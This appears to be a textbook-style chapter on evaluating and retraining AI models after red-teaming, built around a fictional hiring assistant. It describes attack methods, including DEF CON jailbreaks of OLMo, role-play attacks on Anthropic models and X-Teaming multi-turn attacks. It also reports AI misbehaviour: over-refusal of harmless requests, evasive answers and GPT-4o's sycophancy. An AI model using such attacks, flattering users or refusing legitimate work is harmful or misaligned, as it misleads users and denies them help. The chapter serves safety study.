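A clear rule can remove much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave them all the same 200 tweets to label. The first group gave their personal opinion on whether each tweet was hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20 (using a version of kappa for more than two raters). The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group got only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was no better than the first group's, at 0.15. This is a good reason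 to give annotators the invented company's full rule, including its table of examples.

Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing between two aims before annotation begins. A prescriptive project asks annotators to apply one written rule, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake or the rule is incomplete. A descriptive project asks annotators for their own beliefs, and disagreement is part of the result. The invented company needs a prescriptive project to enforce its policy. High agreement would show only that annotators understood the rule, since they can also apply an unfair rule consistently. The company could use a descriptive project when it writes the rule, to find out what applicants consider harmful.

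Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbot responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, largely because they followed different clinical approaches. Averaging their scores might produce a number that matches none of those approaches. If the company hires specialists to judge how the assistant treats a despairing applicant, it should ask them to agree on an approach first.

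An annotator's background is a weak predictor of how they will rate harm. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits explained so little partly because the prompts varied widely, and the annotators rated requests, not responses. Still, the company shouldn't assume that one older annotator represents the views of all older applicants.

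### For and against majority vote

Most projects settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This works well when there is a right answer and people occasionally miss it. If annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five. A vote also produces a single label, which the company needs to calculate a failure rate.

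Majority voting fails when only a minority of raters recognise a harm. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of the group a text targets are usually well placed to judge it, because they have relevant experience and would suffer the harm. Age is an obvious example for the invented company. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can view ageing differently from crowdworkers, most of whom are younger, and that a majority vote hides this difference.

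Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people would object to calling a 61-year-old "surprisingly" open to new technology. In a majority vote, a panel of one older and four younger annotators would reject the phrase only about 15% of the time, compared with 94% for a panel of five older annotators. Adding more people in the same proportions would make the first panel even less likely to object, because the vote would reflect the majority's view more reliably.

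Classifiers trained on majority labels are also less reliable on cases where annotators disagree. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one on HateXplain and found that it matched the majority label on 80% of the posts where annotators had agreed but only 58% of those where they hadn't. Training on the full split of votes did not significantly help. A company that used such a classifier as its judge and looked only at the overall accuracy of 69% would not see that its verdicts were least reliable on borderline cases.

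*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, describes a move towards keeping the whole distribution of labels. This preserves minority views, but the company still has to decide whether to act on a reference that two of five people consider harmful. Estimating the distribution well also takes many raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each person's rating habits, the best number of raters per item for one kind of comparison on DICES rose from 40 to 100.

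Another option is to count a text as harmful if any group objects to it. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something similar, adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. This catches more harmful texts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. If five annotators each independently flag 3% of good references by mistake, about 14% of good references will get at least one flag.

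Giving the targeted group the final say would avoid some of these false alarms, but its members also disagree with each other. Their judgments may also be similar to those of outsiders. Weidinger and colleagues found this for stereotypes but not for hate speech.

For the invented company, a majority vote is good enough for clear breaches, such as a joke about an applicant's accent. When annotators disagree, they should first check whether someone misread the text or the rule has a gap. If neither explains the disagreement, the company should ask several members of the affected group and keep every rating. It can then publish two failure rates, one based on the majority and one based on that group's judgment, and say in advance which one it will use to decide whether the assistant is ready to launch.

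## Recording findings and choosing a remedy

Once the judges agree that something is a failure, a tester has to describe it to people who weren't there, clearly enough for an engineer to reproduce it and a manager to decide how urgent it is. A screenshot of one bad reference is of little use to either.

### What a usable record holds

Here is how the invented company might record the 5-point gap between references for applicants with white British and British Pakistani names.

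| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Input | 400 made-up applicant files and the manager's exact request, each sent once under a white British name and once under a Pakistani one |
| System and settings | Launch version on the company's website, used from London on 3 March; temperature 0.7; model version, standing instructions and filter settings attached |
| Output | All 800 references, including the 354 pairs with matching results |
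| Rule broken | Applicants with the same record get the same recommendation |
| How often | 83.25% of white British versions and 78.25% of Pakistani versions recommended without reservation; gap of 5 points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.3); not yet repeated with new files |
| Who suffers | Applicants with Pakistani names, who may never see the reference |
| Severity | 3 out of 4 for an applicant who loses a recommendation |
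| Judge and reasons | Two annotators read every reference with the name hidden; the paired files differ only in the name |
| Proposed owner | Head of the references feature, to choose a remedy by 17 March |

Much of the record describes the settings because the same model can behave differently in different products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the person accessed it and where the person was, since location determines which law applies. Most reporting forms only have a field for the model's name.

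The record includes the pairs that showed no difference so that nobody can accuse the tester of picking only the worst cases. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a DEF CON event in August 2024 where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The organisers' software logged every prompt and response, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that had found no flaw.

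The company's policy has no rule to enter in the "rule broken" field for this finding. Its two rules, against stereotyping and demeaning content, apply to individual texts, and each of the 800 references might pass both. The company has to add a rule on equal treatment before it can call this finding a failure.

Testers can also easily name the wrong victim when they record a finding. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One expert complained that the survey had no category for a person who loses a job or a loan through a biased system. That person isn't the system's user, and neither is the applicant here, since the manager requests the reference.

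### Scoring severity

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a flaw up to 10 points. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets out the formula for version 3.1. One part, exploitability, measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw. The other measures damage:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

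C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If any logged-in applicant can read another's CV, C is 0.56 and the other two are zero, so the impact is 3.6. Exploitability adds just over 2.8, and the total rounds up to 6.5. The biased reference causes none of the three losses, so its impact is zero, and any flaw with zero impact gets an overall score of zero.

According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), the scale has no direct way to represent even some attacks on language models, such as flooding a service with prompts to run up its costs, so different attacks end up with similar scores.

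The score for an ethics finding has to start from what happens to the person. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) separates representational harm, which reinforces a group's low standing, from allocative harm, which unfairly denies people resources or opportunities. A joke about an accent is representational harm, and a lost recommendation is allocative harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) grades harm to users from 1 to 7, partly by whether they can recover, with temporary setbacks at 3 and job loss at 5. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) explains that recovery matters because nobody can repair or compensate for an irreversible harm.

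Saeri and colleagues' own five-level scale is too coarse for a single product. Its bottom level for unequal treatment includes "noticeable bias", and the top two are for systemic oppression, so almost anything the invented assistant did would score 1 or 2. The company could write its own scale:

| Level | Harm to dignity or wellbeing | Harm to opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A clumsy phrase that the applicant can ignore | A duller reference that still recommends her |
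| 2 | Praise or advice based on a stereotype | A reservation that another referee could offset |
| 3 | Open contempt for the applicant's group | A lost chance that she can't trace or appeal |
| 4 | Encouragement to self-harm | Exclusion by every employer that uses the assistant |

A lost recommendation won't always keep someone from getting the job. The company scores it 3 because neither the company nor the applicant can tell when it does.

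### A rare grave failure and a common milder one

Suppose the assistant writes 600 references a year for applicants with Pakistani names. A 5-point gap means about 30 of those applicants lose a recommendation. Suppose also that 1,000 despairing applicants write to the assistant each year, and that it encourages self-harm in one of every 2,000 such conversations. That is one case every two years on average.

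Multiplying the yearly number of cases by the severity level gives 30 × 3 = 90 for the gap and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the encouragement to self-harm. The gap looks 45 times as urgent, but only because the calculation counts encouraging someone to harm himself as a third worse than losing a recommendation. The severity levels rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

A better approach is to compare the two harms. There are 60 lost recommendations for each case of encouragement to self-harm, so the gap should come first only if 60 lost recommendations are worse than one such case, and most people would probably say they aren't.

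The rare failure's frequency is also very uncertain. If the team saw it once in 2,000 tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 360.

Some scales combine severity and likelihood in one grade. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four grades, from negligible to high. A response gets the top grade if the worst harm it could cause is grave, but the bottom grade if harm is extremely unlikely. A grave but very rare failure could therefore get either grade, depending on what the grader considers extremely unlikely. The company should record severity and frequency separately. It could let any level 4 finding block the launch, and rank the rest by how many people they affect and how badly.

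### From single failures to classes

In the forklift driver's reference, the assistant called him "surprisingly" open to new technology. Suppose it also writes that a 58-year-old nurse may find electronic records difficult, though nothing in her file suggests it. The wording and the jobs differ, but in both cases the assistant has guessed from someone's age that they are bad with technology. The company should record both findings as one class, because the same change would probably fix both.

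Showing that a class of failures exists takes more work than finding one example. At the DEF CON event, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it demonstrated a known kind of failure once without showing that it was systematic. The organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges turned down his single prompts, but he learned to show that whole types of request got past the filter and eventually earned $2,350.

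A class also helps to locate the fault. While processing these reports, McGregor and colleagues found that OLMo's safety filter sent flagged requests back to the model with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking them. The model didn't always follow that instruction, and retraining the filter to recognise more harmful requests wouldn't have fixed this.

### Choosing the remedy

The company has five main options. The times are rough guesses for a small firm.

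| Remedy | Time | What it reaches | Main side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | Every conversation in this product, if the model obeys | Other answers may change too |
| Add a filter | Days | Text that is recognisably bad on its own | It blocks some harmless text |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Every product that uses the model, and perhaps requests nobody tested | The model may refuse more or get worse at other tasks |
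| Redesign the feature | Weeks or months | Every case that depends on the old design | The product may become less convenient |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Everything the feature does | Users lose its benefits and may turn to something worse |

A filter can catch many jokes about accents but not the 5-point gap, which is visible only when many references are compared. New instructions are worth trying because they take little effort, but they didn't remove the bias in the hiring tests described earlier. Retraining could fix more, but a company that rents its model may have to ask the developer to do it.

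A redesign is the most promising remedy for this gap. The manager could choose whether to recommend the applicant, and the assistant would write the text to match that choice. Managers may be biased too, but the assistant would no longer change the recommendation because of a name. It could still write more warmly about some applicants than others, so the company would have to test the new version for that.

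If the assistant encourages self-harm, the company should immediately withdraw it from conversations with distressed applicants and show them how to reach crisis support. The company can then work on a lasting fix.

Changing only the documentation is a weaker form of withdrawal. When one DEF CON participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, the organisers amended the model's documentation to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues think this will substantially reduce harm among responsible users. However, the change doesn't protect people who never read the documentation, and OLMo could still give the advice. McGregor and colleagues also advise organisations to prohibit any use if they have nobody qualified to judge reports about it, and to train the model to refuse it.

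### Where organisations lose findings

A company can record a problem clearly and identify a suitable remedy, yet still not act. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive and could delay the release.

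One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found a way to interrupt the sensors that fed an AI weather service. The leaders were at first amused by the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design.

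Other failures were never recorded. One social media company gave each tester a list of keywords to monitor, and the team discussed nothing beyond the lists. A manager elsewhere told testers to avoid attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them, but testers should check whether those fixes exist and work. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on safety because regulators would go after the worst.

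Testers also had little power to insist. One government project had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving users and testing throughout development, when changes are easier to make. Their interviews are good evidence of how findings get lost, but not of how often it happens. Most of the accounts come from testers, whose managers might describe the same events differently. Some of the most dramatic accounts concern security.

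The invented company risks the same problem because it tests for only two weeks, just before launch. It should name an owner for each kind of finding before testing starts. An owner who decides not to fix something should record why, and someone outside the product team should have to agree with the decision.

### Reporting a flaw from outside

A rejected applicant with some training in statistics might discover the gap herself but have no way to report it to the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the companies, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that addressed harmful or insecure output, 10 accepted such reports and 12 excluded them. Companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws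 included that the model was behaving as expected and that the flaw had no measurable effect on security.

About 5% of the companies in the study accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet these problems made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving those companies. The 41% may be too high, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage. Some companies may also accept such reports without saying so. The travel company Skyscanner is one exception to the general neglect of bias. It gives outsiders a sample query for testing whether its AI is biased.

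The applicant may also want to hide her name from a company she hopes will hire her. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and early 2026 allow anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a central body label each report with the models it concerns, so that developers could subscribe to reports about their own models.

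Her legal protection depends largely on the company. A safe harbour clause is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the others. If a policy excludes bias, someone who tests for it may not be covered. American copyright law has exemptions for security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. No company's promise can protect someone who illegally keeps child sexual abuse material as evidence. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and directs people to the proper authorities, but only one of the 12 existing systems included guidance on this.

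### What to publish

Developers disclose some findings in system cards, documents published with a new model. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 includes a selection of harmful prompts with the model's answers before and after safety training. These examples show what kinds of failure testers found, but readers also need failure rates, the rules for judging answers and a list of the harms that nobody tested for.

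Publishing the full set of prompts lets outsiders check the developer's figures and test other models. Anthropic released the attacks from its 2022 crowdworker study, which made the later comparison with STAR possible. But McGregor and colleagues point out that disclosure can guide bad actors to flaws the developer hasn't fixed. Sinha and colleagues recommend preparing for longer delays before publication when a flaw has no known fix, especially in open models, because a developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

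Some prompts are more dangerous to publish than others. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon is useful to an attacker, so testers should send it privately to the affected developers and publish only a general description. The invented company's 400 applicant files wouldn't help anyone cause harm, so the company could publish them in full with all 800 references. It should be more careful with conversations based on testers' own lives, like those in the South Korean study, because someone who knows the testers might recognise the stories even without names. The company should ask testers for consent to take part and, separately, for permission to publish, and let them withdraw a conversation before publication.

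## Retraining on the findings and checking the result

Suppose the invented company decides to retrain its assistant because the assistant keeps guessing from applicants' ages that they are bad with technology. The testers' records describe what went wrong, but before a model can learn from them, someone has to supply either a better answer or a way to score new ones.

### From a finding to a training example

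The simplest option is a corrected answer. An editor rewrites the forklift driver's reference without "surprisingly", and the company adds the manager's request and the new text to its training data. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the corrected reference. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens higher probabilities. However, the model learns to imitate one text when many others would have been just as fair.

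The company can also keep both references and train a preference model on the pair. If y₊ is the better reference and y₋ the worse one, the usual loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The preference model gives each reference a score r, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the fair reference. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the fair reference scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training makes a larger adjustment to the model to reverse the order. The company then uses the scores to train the assistant that writes the references, or to pick the best of several drafts.

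Reinforcement learning can also work from the request alone, so nobody has to write an example answer. The assistant writes several references for the forklift driver, and a judge gives each one a 1 if it follows the rule against stereotyping and a 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write references like those that scored 1. The assistant will also learn any stereotyping that the judge misses.

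### Build it, break it, fix it

In an early example of the whole cycle, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier for offensive messages, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would pass as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new acquaintance. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them and had crowdworkers attack it again.

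Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their attacks also became subtler, with less swearing and more use of "not".

The researchers checked whether this was just because the classifier had more data. They asked other workers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat, and trained a second classifier on those. They compared the two using F1, a measure that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On messages from the adversarial rounds that neither classifier had trained on, the one trained on attacks scored 68 and the second scored 42. On ordinary offensive messages, the one trained on attacks scored 84 and the second scored 88.

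The progress didn't fully carry over to conversations. When workers could reply within one, their average score rose again to 2.89, because they could now imply something offensive. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt himself.

The retrained classifier also flagged too many harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia comments, the share of offensive comments it caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments in the data, it caught about five more than before and wrongly flagged about 35 harmless ones, up from about 14.

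### Anthropic's 2022 study

Three years later Anthropic applied the idea to chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four types, and the workers didn't know which one they were talking to.

| Type | How the researchers made it | How hard it was to break |
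| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Gave the model one example conversation to continue from | Easy at every size |
| Prompted | Gave it 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Had the prompted model write 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful | Hardest overall |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained the prompted model to earn high scores from the preference model | Harder as the models grew |

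At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a failure and produced a training pair. The researchers trained the preference model on pairs from the largest prompted model, which is why that model alone received 17,739 attacks. The worker only compared the two answers, so the "better" one may still be unacceptable.

Rejection sampling made it hard to get harmful answers from the models, but Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that it did so largely by making the models evasive. An answer that avoids the question can hardly be harmful, so the method is likely to select it as the least harmful. If the model avoids the question in only 10% of its tries, at least one of 16 answers will do so about 81% of the time. The researchers had seen this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in earlier work, and trained their preference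 models to predict both.

The result for reinforcement learning is uncertain because it depends on the measure used. Larger models were clearly harder to break when the researchers measured harm with the preference model, but the models had been trained to maximise that preference model's scores. The workers' ratings of their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings were also unreliable. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on attack success was low, with a kappa of 0.32, or 0.49 after reducing the scale to success or failure.

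The data also had gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them saved time by reusing a template that asked for insults for one group after another. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, two were 65 or older. When Anthropic's own staff tested the reinforcement-learning model, they found that it became offensive when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the workers' data. Retraining on those data would help a model resist this attack only if what it learned from other attacks carried over.

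### ReSI

The researchers in 2019 and 2022 chose the training method themselves and kept to it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a system that searches for a new method each time. They tested it on four recent open models, from the Qwen, Ministral, DeepSeek and Safin families.

Each round starts with three automated attackers, which disguise harmful requests in many ways and send them to the model. The system keeps the attacks that a judge, GPT-4o, gives the worst of five scores. It then runs short trials that pair each attacker's successful attacks with each of several training methods, usually with 512 attacks per trial. The two most promising pairings go on to full training, where the system adjusts the data and settings if something goes wrong. The best resulting model that passes a set of checks becomes the target for the next round. If none passes, the system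 keeps the current model and stops.

Training on attacks alone could make a model forget earlier fixes or lose unrelated skills, so the system can mix three kinds of data:

λ(new attacks) + λ(replay) + λ(general tasks) = 1

Each λ is a share of the training examples. Replay examples come from earlier safety training, and general tasks are ordinary requests with good answers. In DeepSeek's third round, 60% of the 8,400 examples came from new safety data, 20% from replay and 20% from general tasks.

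The safety data also contain harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For the invented assistant, one user might ask for a false reason to reject a pregnant applicant, and another might ask for an honest letter telling a pregnant applicant that someone more experienced got the job. A model that refuses every request containing the word "pregnant" will wrongly refuse the second one. In DeepSeek's third round, the new safety data contained about four harmless requests for every harmful one.

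One of the training methods builds the same idea into its reward:

- for a harmful request, R = S
- for a harmless request, R = S × C

S is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. C is 1 if the answer does everything the user asked and 0 if it refuses any part of the request. Refusing a harmless request is safe, so S is 1, but C is 0 and the reward is 0.

Before this training starts, the model answers each request eight times, and the system drops any request for which all eight answers earn the same reward. The method learns by comparing answers to the same request, so it would learn nothing from identical rewards. Dropping these requests saves computing but works badly for rare failures. If the assistant stereotypes an applicant in 2% of references, eight answers will include a failure only about 15% of the time. The rest of the time, the system will drop the request as already solved.

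### What the checks caught and what they missed

To pass, a retrained model must resist more attacks than the previous version. Its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions must also each be no more than three percentage points below the original model's. If these scores were compared with the previous version's instead, the model could lose three points in every round and be nine points worse after three rounds.

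In one case, Qwen resisted most attacks after training on more of them, but its score for following instructions fell from 98% to 92%. The system rejected this version because of the lower score, but used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, the model scored 96%, which was enough to pass, and resisted attacks better.

The main test was X-Teaming, an attack that none of the training had used. In this attack, a team of language models plans a conversation and adapts it over up to seven turns, with up to ten plans for each harmful goal. Its average success rate across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues also tested four leading models for comparison, and the attack succeeded least often against GPT-5.6-Luna, at 56.69%.

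| Model | X-Teaming success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | Hard science questions answered correctly, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
| Safin | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

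These are large improvements, and in two models they came with fewer refusals of harmless requests. But an attack counts as successful only if the judge gives the answer the worst possible score, so an answer with the second-worst score counts as resisted even though it contains clearly prohibited material. The same judge also chose the attacks for training, so a kind of harm it tends to miss could be absent from both the training and the test.

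Ministral's score fell five points on the science questions and three points on a broad test of knowledge. The system's checks didn't cover either test, so these drops couldn't cause it to reject the update. Part of the loss could be chance, since each figure comes from a single run, but two rival training methods also lowered both scores.

The checks were also small. With only 50 harmless requests, a model fails after two extra refusals, a drop of four points. If retraining really cut a model's rate of answering harmless requests from 100% to 94%, the model would still pass about one time in five. The checks also shared some questions with the final tests of harmless requests and instruction-following, so the good results on those tests are not independent evidence.

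None of this work addressed unequal treatment. ReSI learns from requests that are harmful in themselves, and its judge evaluates one answer at a time.

### Memorised attacks

A model can learn to recognise an attack without learning what was wrong with its answer. After retraining, the invented assistant might replace "surprisingly open to new technology" with "impressively comfortable with computers for his generation".

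Zheng and colleagues also trained Ministral with A3, an existing method that makes paired harmful and harmless requests. The success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of disguised requests, fell from 85% to 20%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 100% to 96%. A team that tested only with WildJailbreak would have thought the problem mostly solved. X-Teaming makes many attempts at each goal, which explains some of the difference, but ReSI reduced X-Teaming's success rate to 28% on the same model.

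Dinan and colleagues' classifier had the same weakness. After one round of retraining, it scored 72 on new messages from that round but only 32 on messages from the third round. The gap is partly by design, because workers in the third round had to write messages that got past a later, stronger version of it.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal is the most common side effect of safety training, and the wording of the training examples contributes to it. Many of these examples start with a stock apology and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts and found that the stock phrases lead a model to rely on superficial cues. It may learn, for example, to refuse a question about where to shoot a good photo because it resembles one about shooting a person. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept the model about as safe. The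 invented company's corrected answer to the manager who wants to reject a pregnant applicant should therefore explain why that would be discrimination and leave out "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

How often current models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on which requests are tested. In Anthropic's tests in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the next Opus model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent several public prompt sets to six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder one. A developer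 can therefore report a much higher or lower rate by choosing different prompts, and a company that wants to know its own rate should collect real requests from its users.

Sometimes a separate classifier blocks a request, and retraining the model would not change that. On the hardest part of another set, OR-Bench, Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, still block some harmless requests, which it accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin against cyberattacks.

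Studies disagree on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 32 leading systems that found a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open models. Over-refusal rates in those models ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Airavata had the highest rate but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B had rates below 1% for both.

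The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither shows what happens when a developer retrains one particular model. Before-and-after results are more useful for that, and they vary. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that one method of safety training raised refusals on 1,000 deliberately difficult harmless prompts from 53% to 66%, while a rival method that was about as safe led the model to refuse almost all of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. ReSI made two of its four models refuse less. Safety training therefore often makes models refuse more harmless requests, but developers can avoid some of that increase.

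A model can also discriminate by refusing harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave its highest rate of harmful answers, 9%, to prompts about people with mental disabilities. Averaging over all groups would hide these differences in refusals and harmful answers.

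### A worked trade-off

Suppose the invented company tests the assistant before and after retraining on 1,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones about sensitive subjects, such as pregnancy, illness and religion.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on 1,000 harmful requests | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) |
| Refusals of 5,000 harmless requests | 150 (3%) | 450 (9%) |

The company could announce that failures had fallen by 75%, even though the assistant now handles 5,530 of the 6,000 requests correctly, down from 5,770. The total fell because the assistant refuses 300 more harmless requests, five for each failure it avoids.

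Whether this is worth it depends on how often each kind of request comes up in real use. Failures on harmful requests fall by six percentage points and refusals of harmless ones rise by six, so the number of extra refusals per avoided failure equals the number of harmless requests per harmful one. That number is five in the test. If managers and applicants send 200 harmless sensitive requests for every harmful one, there will be 200 extra refusals for each avoided failure.

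That loss may be acceptable if the failure is encouraging someone to harm himself, but it's far too great if the failure is a clumsy phrase in a reference. Refusals can also harm people, since a despairing applicant may take a stock refusal as one more rejection.

The company should also compare the retrained assistant with other versions. Suppose it retrains again with paired harmless requests and gets 30 failures and 180 refusals. The first, stricter version avoids ten more failures but refuses 270 more harmless requests. That is 27 extra refusals for each failure avoided in the test, and more than a thousand at the real mix of requests. A limit like ReSI's, which lets the refusal rate rise by three percentage points, would have ruled out the stricter version, which adds six, and accepted the second, which adds 0.6. The company should set the limit before it sees the results, and can set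 a looser one for its gravest harms.

### Overcorrection

Developers can also overcorrect a model. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people, three weeks after launching it, because it had produced images like the multiracial Nazi-era soldiers. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce players of the same ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

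Raghavan doesn't say how much of this came from retraining and how much from changes outside the model, such as the words Google silently added to users' prompts. Either method could easily lead to this mistake. The model would have passed a test that only counted how many kinds of people appeared.

The invented company could make a similar mistake with age. If all its new training examples praise older applicants' computer skills, the assistant may start inventing these skills for people who don't have them. The training data should therefore include an older applicant who told the interviewer he struggles with computers, paired with a reference that reports this fairly.

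### The GPT-4o update

Retraining can also create a fault that nobody tests for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

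For example, suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the main reward, but two points less on users' ratings. If the main reward counts for 80% and the ratings for 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the shares change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training would then favour flattery, even though neither reward had changed.

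OpenAI's update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

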